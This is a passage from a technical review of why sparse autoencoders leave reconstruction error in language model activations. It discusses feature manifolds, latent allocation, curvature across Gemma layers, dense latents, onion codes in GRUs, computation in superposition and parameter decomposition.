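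$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n} \sin^2\varphi \, d\varphi \;\approx\; \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right)^2$$

With 16 latents the error is 1.3 percent of the squared length. With seven, one for each day, it is about 6 percent.

If two neighbouring latents can be active at once, the error is zero, because any point between their directions is a sum of positive multiples of them. The circle has the same curvature in both cases, so the error depends on L0 as well as on curvature.

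The error is zero only if the encoder returns the right strengths. With four latents at right angles, a ReLU encoder does this exactly by computing the two coordinates and their negatives, then setting the negative values to zero. With 16 latents, each strength would have to peak sharply at its latent's direction, but a single matrix multiplication gives a smooth peak. If the encoder measures each latent's strength along that latent's own direction, uses the same scale and bias for all of them, and keeps the two strongest active, the lowest possible error is about 0.7 percent. A dictionary of four latents can therefore have a lower error than one of 16 at the same L0.

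On a manifold of $d$ dimensions, $n$ latents lie roughly $n^{-1/d}$ apart, so with one active latent the squared error falls as $n^{-2/d}$. For a ten-dimensional manifold this is $n^{-0.2}$, the same curve as the tail of rare discrete features with $a = 1.2$ in the section on dictionary size. We therefore cannot tell from the scaling curve whether an SAE is failing to capture a manifold or rare discrete features.

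The number of active latents changes how fast the error falls. With $d + 1$ active, the SAE can approximate a smooth manifold by flat pieces, and the error falls as $n^{-4/d}$. If the SAE can have an active latent for every dimension of the space that contains the manifold, the error disappears at a modest width. For example, a ten-dimensional sphere sits in 11 dimensions, so 22 latents with 11 active reconstruct it perfectly. With only one active, it takes about 15,000 randomly placed latents to bring the error down to 20 percent.

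### How an SAE divides its latents among features

The number of latents that a manifold can absorb matters because they might otherwise go to rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analysed this trade-off by adapting a model that Ari Brill had developed for the scaling of whole neural networks. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the average loss separates into

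$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $N$ is the dictionary size, and $L_i$ is the loss on feature $i$, including the sparsity penalty. Training then amounts to choosing the $n_i$.

A discrete feature of fixed strength needs only one latent, and a second does not reduce the error. If all features are like this and their frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-a}$, the part of the loss that adding latents can remove falls as $N^{-(a-1)}$, the same rate as for the tail of rare features.

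On a manifold, each additional latent may reduce the loss a little further. In the model, $L_i(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$ for every feature. At the optimum, adding one latent to any feature must reduce the total loss by the same amount, so $n_i$, the number of latents assigned to feature $i$, is proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. The behavior as the dictionary grows depends on whether $\beta$ is larger or smaller than $a - 1$.

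| | $\beta > a - 1$ | $\beta < a - 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls as | $N^{-(a-1)}$ | $N^{-\beta}$ |
| Number of features with any latents | proportional to $N$ | proportional to $N^{(1+\beta)/a}$ |
| Main use of added latents | rarer features | finer coverage of common manifolds |

In the right-hand column, latents concentrate on common manifolds. With $a = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary 64 times wider covers only 18 times as many features. A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most frequent feature was a manifold with a small $\beta$ and all the others were discrete. A dictionary of 100 million latents covered 3 million features, and most of the other latents represented the manifold.

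The list of features in this simulation is complete, and all but one of them are discrete, yet an SAE would need an enormous width to cover it. The large remaining error would consist of ordinary features left without latents. If the loss falls at the rate calculated above for one active latent, $\beta$ is $2/d$. With $a = 1.5$, latents would accumulate on manifolds of more than four dimensions.

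### Whether real SAEs are in this regime

Michaud and colleagues say they do not resolve whether SAEs trained on real models behave this way, because they know neither the frequencies of the true features nor the shapes of the manifolds. They looked for indirect evidence about both.

They first trained small ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As the dictionary grew, the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. The penalty accounts for much of this. Four latents at right angles can already reconstruct the circle, but their activations add up to $4/\pi$, or 1.27, on average. With many latents, one nearly always points close to the direction of the input, and the sum approaches 1. Dividing a manifold among more latents can therefore lower the training loss with little effect on the reconstruction. On spheres with more dimensions, the loss was still falling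 at 10,000 latents. For dimensions 6 to 8, the fitted $\beta$ was about 0.05.

All these points were at the same distance from zero. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about $2d$ latents, where $d$ here is the dimension of the space containing the feature. The SAE seemed to have learned a set of axes, with one latent for each direction along each axis. JumpReLU SAEs gave the same result. A likely reason is that a latent can't respond only to a narrow range of directions when the distance varies. A point at distance 2 and 60 degrees from the latent's direction activates the latent as much as a point at distance 1 exactly along that direction.

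Real features usually vary in strength, and the circles in language models vary in radius. Michaud and colleagues therefore say this result is probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause serious problems. They are unsure about manifolds that wind through many additional dimensions.

Their estimate of the frequencies is less helpful. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, a latent's firing rate scaled with its rank to the power of −0.57 and −0.74. They infer that $a - 1$ might be about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the frequency falls as $i^{-a}$, so these slopes give an $a$ of 0.57 to 0.74, and $a - 1$ is negative over the measured range. Taken at face value, this would put the SAEs in the regime where wider SAEs learn new features, whatever the value of $\beta$. Neither reading is strong evidence, since latents that absorb one another or divide a manifold fire at different rates from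 the underlying features, as the paper acknowledges.

Latents crowded onto a manifold should have close neighbours. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a cosine similarity near 1 with their nearest neighbour. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. When Michaud and colleagues checked one of these dictionaries, the neighbours were all dead. Many of the live latents responded to single digits or letters, which might indicate that the SAE had started to cover a manifold and then stopped. This evidence counts against dense crowding, but not against coarse coverage of manifolds with many dimensions, where neighbouring latents can be far apart.

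The regressions by Engels, Smith and Tegmark on Gemma 2 9B offer another test. Suppose an SAE covers a sphere evenly, with one latent active for each input $x$, and leaves a fraction $q$ of the input's squared length as error. By symmetry, the best linear prediction of the error is $qx$, as in the earlier test with masked features, and it accounts for a fraction $q$ of the error. For the circle with 16 latents, a linear map can predict only 1.3 percent of the error. Nearly all the error from covering a manifold in this way is therefore nonlinear, and it should shrink as the latents move closer together.

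At layer 20, however, the nonlinear error stayed constant as dictionaries grew, and only the linear error fell. If the added latents had mainly divided common manifolds more finely, the opposite should have happened. At other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat, so this argument works well only for layer 20. Even there, part of the constant error may come from manifolds that the SAE represents coarsely and never refines.

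### Curvature and scaling across layers

In the work on circles, a manifold is one of the many features that add up to an activation. Zaher and colleagues instead use the word in *The Geometric Wall* for the whole cloud of activations at a layer. They ask whether the shape of this cloud predicts how quickly SAE error falls as the dictionary grows.

They used the 844 Gemma Scope SAEs mentioned earlier, for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At each layer they fitted Gao and colleagues' scaling law without a floor and recorded the width exponent at an L0 of 50. From a separate set of 50,000 activations per layer, they estimated four properties:

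- **Intrinsic dimension** is the number of directions in which the cloud extends locally, estimated from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours.
- **Multi-scale curvature** compares each point's 30 nearest neighbours with its 200 nearest. It measures how much more of the variance lies outside a flat approximation in the larger group.
- **Tangent variation** measures how much the best flat approximation rotates between neighbouring points.
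- **Heterogeneity** measures how much the intrinsic dimension varies within a neighbourhood.

Layers with more curvature had smaller exponents, so widening the dictionary helped less there. Curvature alone accounted for 98 percent of the variation in exponents between layers in the 2B model and 93 percent in the 9B model. When the researchers predicted each layer's exponent from a fit to the others, the figures were 98 and 87 percent.

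Neighbouring layers are so similar that leaving out one at a time is a weak test, so Zaher and colleagues divided the layers into four consecutive blocks, predicted each block from the others, and left out the layers at the boundaries. Because geometry changes with depth, as does almost everything else in a network, they also compared geometry with functions of depth alone. For this test they calculated the exponent directly from two dictionary widths. The table gives $R^2$, which is negative when a prediction does worse than the average exponent would.

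| Predictor | 2B, all layers fitted | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, all layers fitted | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic function of depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Flexible curve (spline) in depth | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Both geometric measures | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

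The relationship also transferred between the two models. A fit to the 2B layers using curvature alone predicted 92 percent of the variation in the 9B exponents, and a fit to the 9B layers predicted 97 percent of the variation in the 2B exponents.

These numbers are impressive for such a simple predictor, but the evidence is correlational. Functions of depth are easy to beat on held-out blocks, because a polynomial that fits one part of a network can predict badly outside it. When Zaher and colleagues removed the part of the exponent that depth explained, geometry could not predict the remainder on held-out layers, nor could depth predict what geometry left unexplained. Any other property that changes smoothly through the network and levels off where curvature does might predict the exponent equally well. To allow for the similarity of neighbouring layers, Zaher and colleagues also shifted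 the exponents along the network relative to the geometry. The true alignment beat every shift, but with so few layers the smallest possible $p$-values were 0.038 and 0.024.

A more basic problem is that the curvature measure can indicate curvature when nothing is curved. Suppose activations are sparse sums of one-dimensional features. All activations with the same active features then lie in one flat piece, and the full set of activations is a collection of such pieces. A point's 30 nearest neighbours may mostly share its piece, while its 200 nearest include points from others. The larger group then has more variance outside the flat approximation, which the measure treats as curvature. Many overlapping combinations of features could therefore make a layer both hard for an SAE and apparently curved. Applying the four measures to synthetic sums of one-dimensional features, such as those in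 SynthSAEBench, would show how large this effect is.

### A controlled experiment on curvature

Dimension and curvature rise and fall together in Gemma, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial manifolds to vary the two separately. Each started as a flat region of 4 to 16 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space. They left 13 flat as controls and bent the rest by adding cosine waves in random directions, with an amplitude drawn independently of the dimension. For each manifold, they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and between 256 and 4,096 latents in total.

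Among the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension accounted for 82 percent of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature for 9 percent. For the error itself at the largest width, curvature accounted for 51 percent of the variation and dimension for 23 percent. The SAEs reconstructed the flat controls almost perfectly, with a relative error below 0.00002. Flatness was sufficient here only because no control had more than 16 dimensions and the SAE had 32 active latents. The Gaussian noise in Gao and colleagues' experiment was also flat, but it filled 768 dimensions and was very hard to reconstruct.

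The cut-off at seven dimensions comes from counting directions. Near any point, a $d$-dimensional manifold extends along $d$ directions, and its curvature can bend it towards at most $d(d+1)/2$ others. If the number of active latents $k$ is at least

$$d + \frac{d(d+1)}{2}$$

the SAE can cover all of them. For $k = 32$ this holds up to $d = 6$, where the sum is 27. At the Gemma layers with the best data, the estimated dimension was between 15 and 26. Even 15 dimensions would need 135 active latents.

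Zaher and colleagues argue that when $k$ is too small, curvature leaves a residual that persists even with unlimited latents. The calculation for tiled manifolds contradicts this for a smooth manifold of limited size. If the latents are dense enough, one of them points almost exactly at any given activation, so a single active latent is enough to reconstruct it closely. The residual they describe is proportional to the squared distance between a point and its neighbours, which goes to zero as width increases. Their experiment does not show a permanent floor either, and they describe the error at 4,096 latents as a finite-width substitute for one. Curvature can therefore make the error fall so slowly that it may look like a floor over practical widths, but it does not by itself impose a limit.

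The floors in Gemma provide only weak support. Zaher and colleagues could fit them at only six layers, three in each model. In both models, ranking the layers by floor gave the same order as ranking them by dimension or by curvature. Three layers would match by chance one time in six, and both models would match one time in 36 if they were independent. The widest dictionaries were also trained on only about a quarter of the tokens that Gao and colleagues' convergence rule suggests, so part of each fitted floor may come from undertraining.

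When the fits assumed no error floor, the width exponent fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature increased across the three layers of the 2B model. When the fits allowed for a floor, the exponent was between 0.38 and 0.40 at all three layers. The correlation with curvature across all 68 layers may therefore reflect how much error remains at large widths more than how fast the rest falls as width increases.

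### How SAEs represent known manifolds

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) started from individual concepts and examined the latents that represent them. They distinguish three outcomes. In *capture*, the same small group of latents is active at every point on the manifold and spans the space containing it. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own region, and the latents rarely fire together. In *dilution*, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group is sufficient.

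The first test used 48 synthetic manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds. As the number of active latents increased from 3 to 25, TopK SAEs with 512 latents went from shattering to capture to dilution. Capture scored highest with about four active latents. Even then, capture can't have been complete, because four of these manifolds together occupy ten or eleven dimensions on average, more than four latents can span.

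The main experiment used layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers filled sentence templates with different values of a concept, such as temperatures, ages, dates or colours, and recorded the activation at the last token. The activations for days of the week formed a circle, those for years a helix, and those for colours a curved surface. Moving an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next changed the model's predictions smoothly, for example from Wednesday to Thursday.

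Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For each concept, they selected the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed the manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which they interpret as dilution. For the years, for example, many SAEs had some latents that responded to the final digit, and so fired once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

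Their standard for capture is somewhat too strict because it allows only one latent per dimension. Latents can't have negative strengths, so covering a circle centred on zero takes at least three latents rather than two, and a simple ReLU encoder needs four. Some of what they count as dilution may therefore be the pairs of opposite latents that Michaud and colleagues found in their toy experiments. The irregular patterns on the years suggest that these pairs don't explain all of it.

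The study provides more evidence about how dictionaries are organised than about what they leave out. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, even if it spreads that geometry over many latents. They do not measure how much of the remaining error lies on the manifolds. Dilution could still increase the total error indirectly. If an SAE with a fixed L0 uses five active latents to represent a circle when two would be enough, it has three fewer for everything else on that token.

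Their results also help explain why separate training runs seem to find different features. The SAEs had divided the same manifold in different ways, so the directions of their latents matched poorly, even though the latents' patterns of activity on points from that manifold matched well.

In their earlier search for circles, Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine similarity between their directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents and found that this one failed to bring together latents for the same concept. Methods based on which latents fire together, or avoid firing together, worked better. One of these recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and also found an unfamiliar one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The comparison was small, with only three concepts and three latents for each, but it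 suggests that the original search may have found few interesting shapes because its method missed them.

### Manifolds and the list of features

The circles show that not every feature is one-dimensional, but activations could still be sparse sums of features. Engels and colleagues propose a revised superposition hypothesis in which an activation is the sum of many sparse, low-dimensional, irreducible features that lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. They note that this is a stricter version of the original hypothesis. A multidimensional feature can always be written as a sum of one-dimensional parts, so the original formula still holds, but the revised version also specifies which parts belong together.

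A complete list of features could therefore still exist, with manifolds as its entries. On this view, an SAE that leaves 1.3 percent of a circle unexplained has found the feature but described it imprecisely, so the error does not mean an entry is missing.

The entries may not have definite boundaries. Irreducibility is scored by degree, so researchers have to decide how much dependence between two coordinates makes them one feature. If days, months and years depend on one another enough, for example, they might count as parts of a single manifold for time. Independence does not always determine a unique set of features either. A round Gaussian cloud separates into independent coordinates along any perpendicular axes, so it meets the definition of reducible, but the definition does not settle which features it reduces to.

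The list explains less as these merged manifolds get wider. In the extreme case, the whole activation space is one manifold with no separate parts, and an SAE only divides it into convenient regions. Zaher and colleagues' measurements don't show whether Gemma is like this, since a sum of many small manifolds also forms a cloud with some dimension and curvature. Bhalla and colleagues argue that geometric objects should replace directions as the basic units of interpretation, but they too model activations as a sum of separate manifolds, and they say they aren't claiming that real networks fit this model.

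The assumption to test is that features are additive. If a model has a separate feature for days, the same move along the circle should have the same effect whatever else the activation contains. The steering experiments on Llama started from one prompt for each concept, so they show that the model uses the curve but not that the curve stays the same in other contexts. If the circle changed shape with the subject of the text, that would be a much more serious problem for a list of features than needing several latents to describe it.

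Even an additive manifold may be harder to isolate than pictures of it suggest. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah suspects that models embed manifolds in more complicated ways than their basic shape requires, to keep nearby values distinguishable. A circle representing days might have most of its variance in one plane and the rest in ripples through many other dimensions. Researchers who saw a clean circle in the main plane could easily dismiss the ripples as noise, and an SAE that learned only the plane would leave them in the error. If the ripples held 10 percent of the feature's variance, the dictionary would miss that 10 percent even though everyone agreed it had found the feature.

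## Dense signals, nonlinear codes and computation that no latent captures

A feature manifold can still be an entry on a list of sparse parts. An activation might also carry things that fit such a list less easily: signals present on most tokens, codes that use the size of a vector as well as its direction, and by-products of the network's own calculations. Researchers have found the first of these in language models, but most of the evidence for the others comes from small networks.

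### Latents that are active on many tokens

SAE training favours sparse latents, but trained SAEs usually contain some that fire very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a dense latent as one that is active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Some earlier researchers treated such latents as a fault of training and added penalties to remove them.

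Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained an SAE, found the subspace that its dense latents span, set the activations to zero within that subspace, and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and an SAE trained on the resulting activations still learned many dense latents. The results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

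The density therefore comes from the activations, but this doesn't show that the activations contain a dense feature. Suppose the activations vary along one line like a Gaussian centred on zero. An SAE needs two opposite latents to cover the line, and each can be active on up to half of all tokens. Both would disappear if a researcher removed that line from the activations. Most latents that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens belong to a pair of opposite latents. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

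Better evidence comes from what the latents do. Sun and colleagues identified six kinds of dense latent in the Gemma Scope SAEs.

| Kind | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Context-binding | The current topic, with a different meaning in each text |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the predicted token, some of which control the model's confidence |
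| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Principal-component | The direction along which activations vary most |

Dense latents can control the model's confidence through a clear mechanism. Before its final step, the model divides each activation by its overall size, so a large component along a direction that the final step ignores shrinks everything else and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the component along one pair of dense latents, the predictions became more certain, but the effect was much smaller when they held the divisor fixed.

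Context-binding latents are harder to reconcile with a list of features. One pair of these latents in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along directions like these and asked a second language model to match the continuations to text that had activated each latent. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the second model marked 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. The latents may work like variables that hold the current topic, in which case no fixed description of the direction would be right, but Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each latent tracks a general property too abstract to recognise.

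They explained fewer than half of the dense latents. At layer 25, 21 of the dense latents, or 20 percent, are alphabet latents, which implies about 105 dense latents in total. These make up less than 1 percent of the dictionary, but each fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so on average at least ten of them are active on a token.

Density conflicts only with the assumption that features are sparse, and how dense a latent is depends on the text. A latent for French would fire rarely on mostly English text and often on a French novel. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses the same 10 percent threshold and looks for language-specific latents among those that fire frequently.

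The error doesn't include what dense latents reconstruct, but it could include weaker dense signals, because an SAE has few active latents to represent them. Suppose 100 perpendicular signals are present on every token and each accounts for 0.1 percent of the variance. Together they account for 10 percent, but an SAE with 60 active latents would usually use them for something stronger. A wider dictionary would help little, although a linear map could recover all 100 signals. Engels and colleagues were describing error of this kind when they estimated that a dense component accounts for about 6 percent of the variance. Sun and colleagues studied the latents and did not measure what the SAEs left out.

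### A code that uses size instead of direction

All the signals in the table have directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024), small networks learned a code that directions alone cannot describe. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and store all their information about earlier tokens in a single vector, the hidden state. Their task was to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order.

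A GRU has gates that control how much of each new token enters the hidden state. In the smallest networks, all the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. Suppose the scales are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the symbols A, B and C have perpendicular directions $y_A$, $y_B$ and $y_C$. The sequence "B A C" becomes

$$h = 1\,y_B + 0.1\,y_A + 0.01\,y_C$$

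To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the largest component, B. It then receives B as its next input and subtracts $y_B$ from the hidden state, which leaves A as the largest component. Once the network has removed A too, only C is left. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

No direction holds the answer to the question "is the second symbol A?" Let $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ be 1 if A is in that position and 0 otherwise. The component of the hidden state along $y_A$ is

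$$a_1 + 0.1\,a_2 + 0.01\,a_3$$

This works like a decimal number whose digits show where A occurs. Any linear readout that responds to A in the second position responds ten times as strongly to A in the first. To read the second digit, the network must first find and remove the first one, which is a nonlinear step.

Csordás and colleagues tested for this code by trying to change one stored symbol and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. They based two kinds of edit on the assumption that the content of each position, or of each pair of neighbouring symbols, has its own linear subspace. A third, the onion edit, subtracted the old symbol's vector and added the new one's, both at a scale learned for that position.

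| Assumed code | 64 dimensions | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
| A scale for each position (onion) | 87% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

The onion edit also works in large networks that have a separate subspace for every position, so its success alone does not identify the code. The stronger evidence is that both linear edits fail at 64 dimensions, although the network repeats 97 percent of sequences correctly. Probes that read the whole sequence at once, including nonlinear ones, also failed at that size, while probes that removed the symbols one by one succeeded.

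This is a counterexample to the strong feature hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks. The hidden state is still a sum of vectors, but scaling a vector changes its meaning, so $0.1\,y_A$ represents an A in the second position rather than a weaker A.

An SAE could score very well on such a code while losing most of its content. In the example, a reconstruction with one active latent returns $y_B$ and explains 99 percent of the squared length, but loses two of the three symbols. A linear map could predict almost none of this error, because the component along $y_A$ is largest when A comes first, which is when the SAE captures it. The loss would therefore count as nonlinear error.

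So far there is little sign of an onion code in large language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists it only for GRUs, and its examples of nonlinear codes in language models are mostly circles and spirals. The closest candidate may be a proposal in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) that the length of an activation encodes a token's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The paper calls this a working hypothesis, and it concerns a single quantity, whereas an onion code stores several items at different scales.

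Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn onion codes, since they also have to fit many features into limited space, but did not test any. A transformer may need one less for remembering a sequence, because attention can retrieve each earlier token separately. The code also suits only memories that the network reads in order. Searching with more flexible tools can mislead, because a sufficiently flexible map between the network and a proposed code may solve the task itself, so a high score wouldn't show that the network uses that code. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), nonlinear maps between a network and a proposed algorithm scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the scores of linear maps followed the network's performance more closely.

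### What "non-feature computation" could mean

Researchers sometimes suggest that the error contains computation instead of features. This could refer to at least three things, which would leave different traces.

**Intermediate quantities.** A network may need a number only partway through a calculation, like the loop counter in Smith's example. If the number is sparse and has its own direction, a large enough dictionary should find it and keep it out of the error. A quantity spread thinly over many directions is more likely to end up in the error. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which reasoning produces one stable component plus Gaussian variation over many other directions. Suppose the stable component has size 1 and the variation has the same total size but covers 100 directions, so that its typical value in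 each direction is 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 keeps the stable component and removes almost all the variation, so about half of the squared length goes into the error. A linear map could recover the variation, as with the weak dense signals. The theorem shows how sparsity could hide such quantities, but it does not measure how much of a language model's error they make up.

**Interference from shared neurons.** *Computation in superposition* means calculating more nonlinear functions than there are neurons, which is more demanding than storing features in superposition. Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of logical tasks, a fixed-depth network needs more width to compute every task than a layer needs just to store the answers.

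Sharing neurons between computations can add small errors to the values read from the activations, as a simple example shows. Suppose a network with 1,000 neurons must compute, for each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 possible inputs, whether both inputs are present. Each neuron is connected to a random tenth of the inputs, adds up those that are present, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero. To check for the pair $a$ and $b$, the network averages the roughly ten neurons connected to both. If only $a$ and $b$ are present, the average is 1, as it should be. If only $a$ and $c$ are present, any of those neurons also connected to $c$ still fire, and the average is about 0.1 when it should be zero.

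With $a$ and $c$ present, each of the 196 other pairs that include one of them gets a false reading of about 0.1. If the network writes every pair along its own perpendicular direction, the squares of these false readings add up to about 2, while the square of the one correct reading is 1. An SAE with the right 4,950 latents and a threshold of 0.5 would have a complete dictionary and correctly identify the only pair present, but it would leave about two thirds of the squared length unexplained.

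This kind of error would appear on most tokens and persist in wider dictionaries. It should also have little effect on the output, because a well-trained network would tend to suppress it. In a toy model in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), removing the connections that arise only from interference reduced the loss below that of the intact network. Removing the reconstruction error from real language models makes their predictions worse, so the error can't consist entirely of harmless interference.

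Researchers disagree about when training produces such computation. One toy network appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traces its advantage to inputs being mixed into the training targets. Without this mixing, the network did no better than one that computed 50 functions and ignored the rest. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a version trained on the fourth power of the error seemed to share its neurons among all the functions. The choice of loss can make this difference. Ignoring 50 functions, with an error of 1 on each, gives a total loss of 50 either way. Computing all 100 with an error of 0.75 on each gives about 56 with squared error but only about 32 with the fourth power. Language models train on neither loss, so the toy results don't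 settle how much interference those models contain.

Attempts to predict an SAE's error from earlier parts of the model have had little success, but this doesn't rule out interference. Those predictions were linear, whereas a false reading from interference depends on which inputs occur together. Predicting the error from combinations of earlier latents would be a fairer test.

**Signals that steer attention.** A transformer decides how much one token should attend to another by comparing a query from the first with a key from the second, both linear functions of the activations. A signal could therefore determine which tokens information comes from without representing anything about the text's meaning. If the signal had low variance, an SAE trained on squared error could omit it with little increase in loss, even though the attention layer relied on it. Replacing the activation with the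 SAE's reconstruction would then change the attention pattern, which would reveal the omission.

Massive activations, which create attention sinks, are one example of such a signal. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of their unexplained nullspace latents track the sink signal, but they did not test this. Anthropic's attribution graphs can't reveal errors in this signal because the method fixes the attention pattern in advance.

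### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition avoids some of these problems by dividing up the network's weights. While an SAE breaks an activation into a few directions that add up to it, parameter decomposition identifies the few parts of the weights that the network needs for a given token, whatever the activation is made of.

Braun and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach as Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, which needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presents a version that needs less compute and recovered known mechanisms in toy models more accurately. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a third version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), to a whole language model.

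VPD writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. The matrix $\Delta$ holds whatever the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. For every token, a second network gives each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a number between $g_c$ and 1, and the model's output should stay nearly the same whichever number is used. An unimportant subcomponent can therefore be kept, scaled down or removed with little effect on the output.

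This requirement is much stricter than only testing the removal of all the unimportant pieces at once. Without it, the method could create a separate piece of weights for every training example and use only that piece on that example, which would match the output perfectly but produce a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. Under the stricter requirement, these pieces would interfere with one another whenever several were switched on. VPD uses gradients to search for damaging combinations, whereas the 2025 version only sampled combinations at random.

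Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. They repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available. By a slightly different count, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all their latents. SAE dictionaries have not shown a similar plateau. The stable count is a good sign that the method isn't endlessly dividing the same parts, although the number might be different with other penalties.

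In layer 1, the method also found two subcomponents that a method allowing only rarely important parts would have missed. A query subcomponent was important on 96.7 percent of tokens and a key subcomponent on 99.8 percent. Together they directed attention to recent tokens across several attention heads, and removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention.

The decomposition also leaves a good deal unexplained. The intact model has a loss of 2.71, and using all the subcomponents without $\Delta$ raises it only to 2.72, so the subcomponents cover nearly everything in the decomposed weights. But when Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the important subcomponents for each token, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, equivalent to stopping the model's training after 8 to 12 percent of the compute. The figure for GPT-4's largest SAE was similar, at 10 percent for a single layer,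 but the models are too different for a close comparison.

The supposedly unimportant pieces also matter in combination. In a search for harmful combinations, the KL divergence from the original output reached 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Some of this may be interference, since a search can add up many small effects from circuits that the model isn't really using. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't think complete robustness is desirable, but they have no principled way to decide how much is enough.

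In one of their examples, a simplified circuit gave the right answer but misrepresented what the model depended on. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicted a closing bracket with probability 0.547. When they removed certain attention subcomponents in layer 1 from the model, the probability fell to 0.015. When they removed the same subcomponents from the circuit, which kept only the important parts of the model, the probability stayed at about 1. Error nodes in SAE circuits guard against a similar misrepresentation.

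Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's computation has separable parts, though it doesn't require activations to be sums of features. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. They also require each piece to read and write along single directions, and they acknowledge that their penalties are only proxies for simplicity. If a model's computation were spread evenly through its weights, the method would either mark almost everything as important or impose divisions that the model doesn't have. It would then have replaced a discrete list of features in the activations with a discrete list of parts in the weights.

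Even so, researchers could use each method to check the other. Each subcomponent reads the activation $x$ by computing $v_c^\top x$, and $x$ is the SAE's reconstruction plus its error $e$. Researchers could train SAEs on the 67-million-parameter model and calculate how much of each important reading comes from $v_c^\top e$. If a few subcomponents relied heavily on the error, their roles would suggest what the dictionary had missed. If nearly all of them relied on it a little, a dense signal or a general fitting problem would be more likely.
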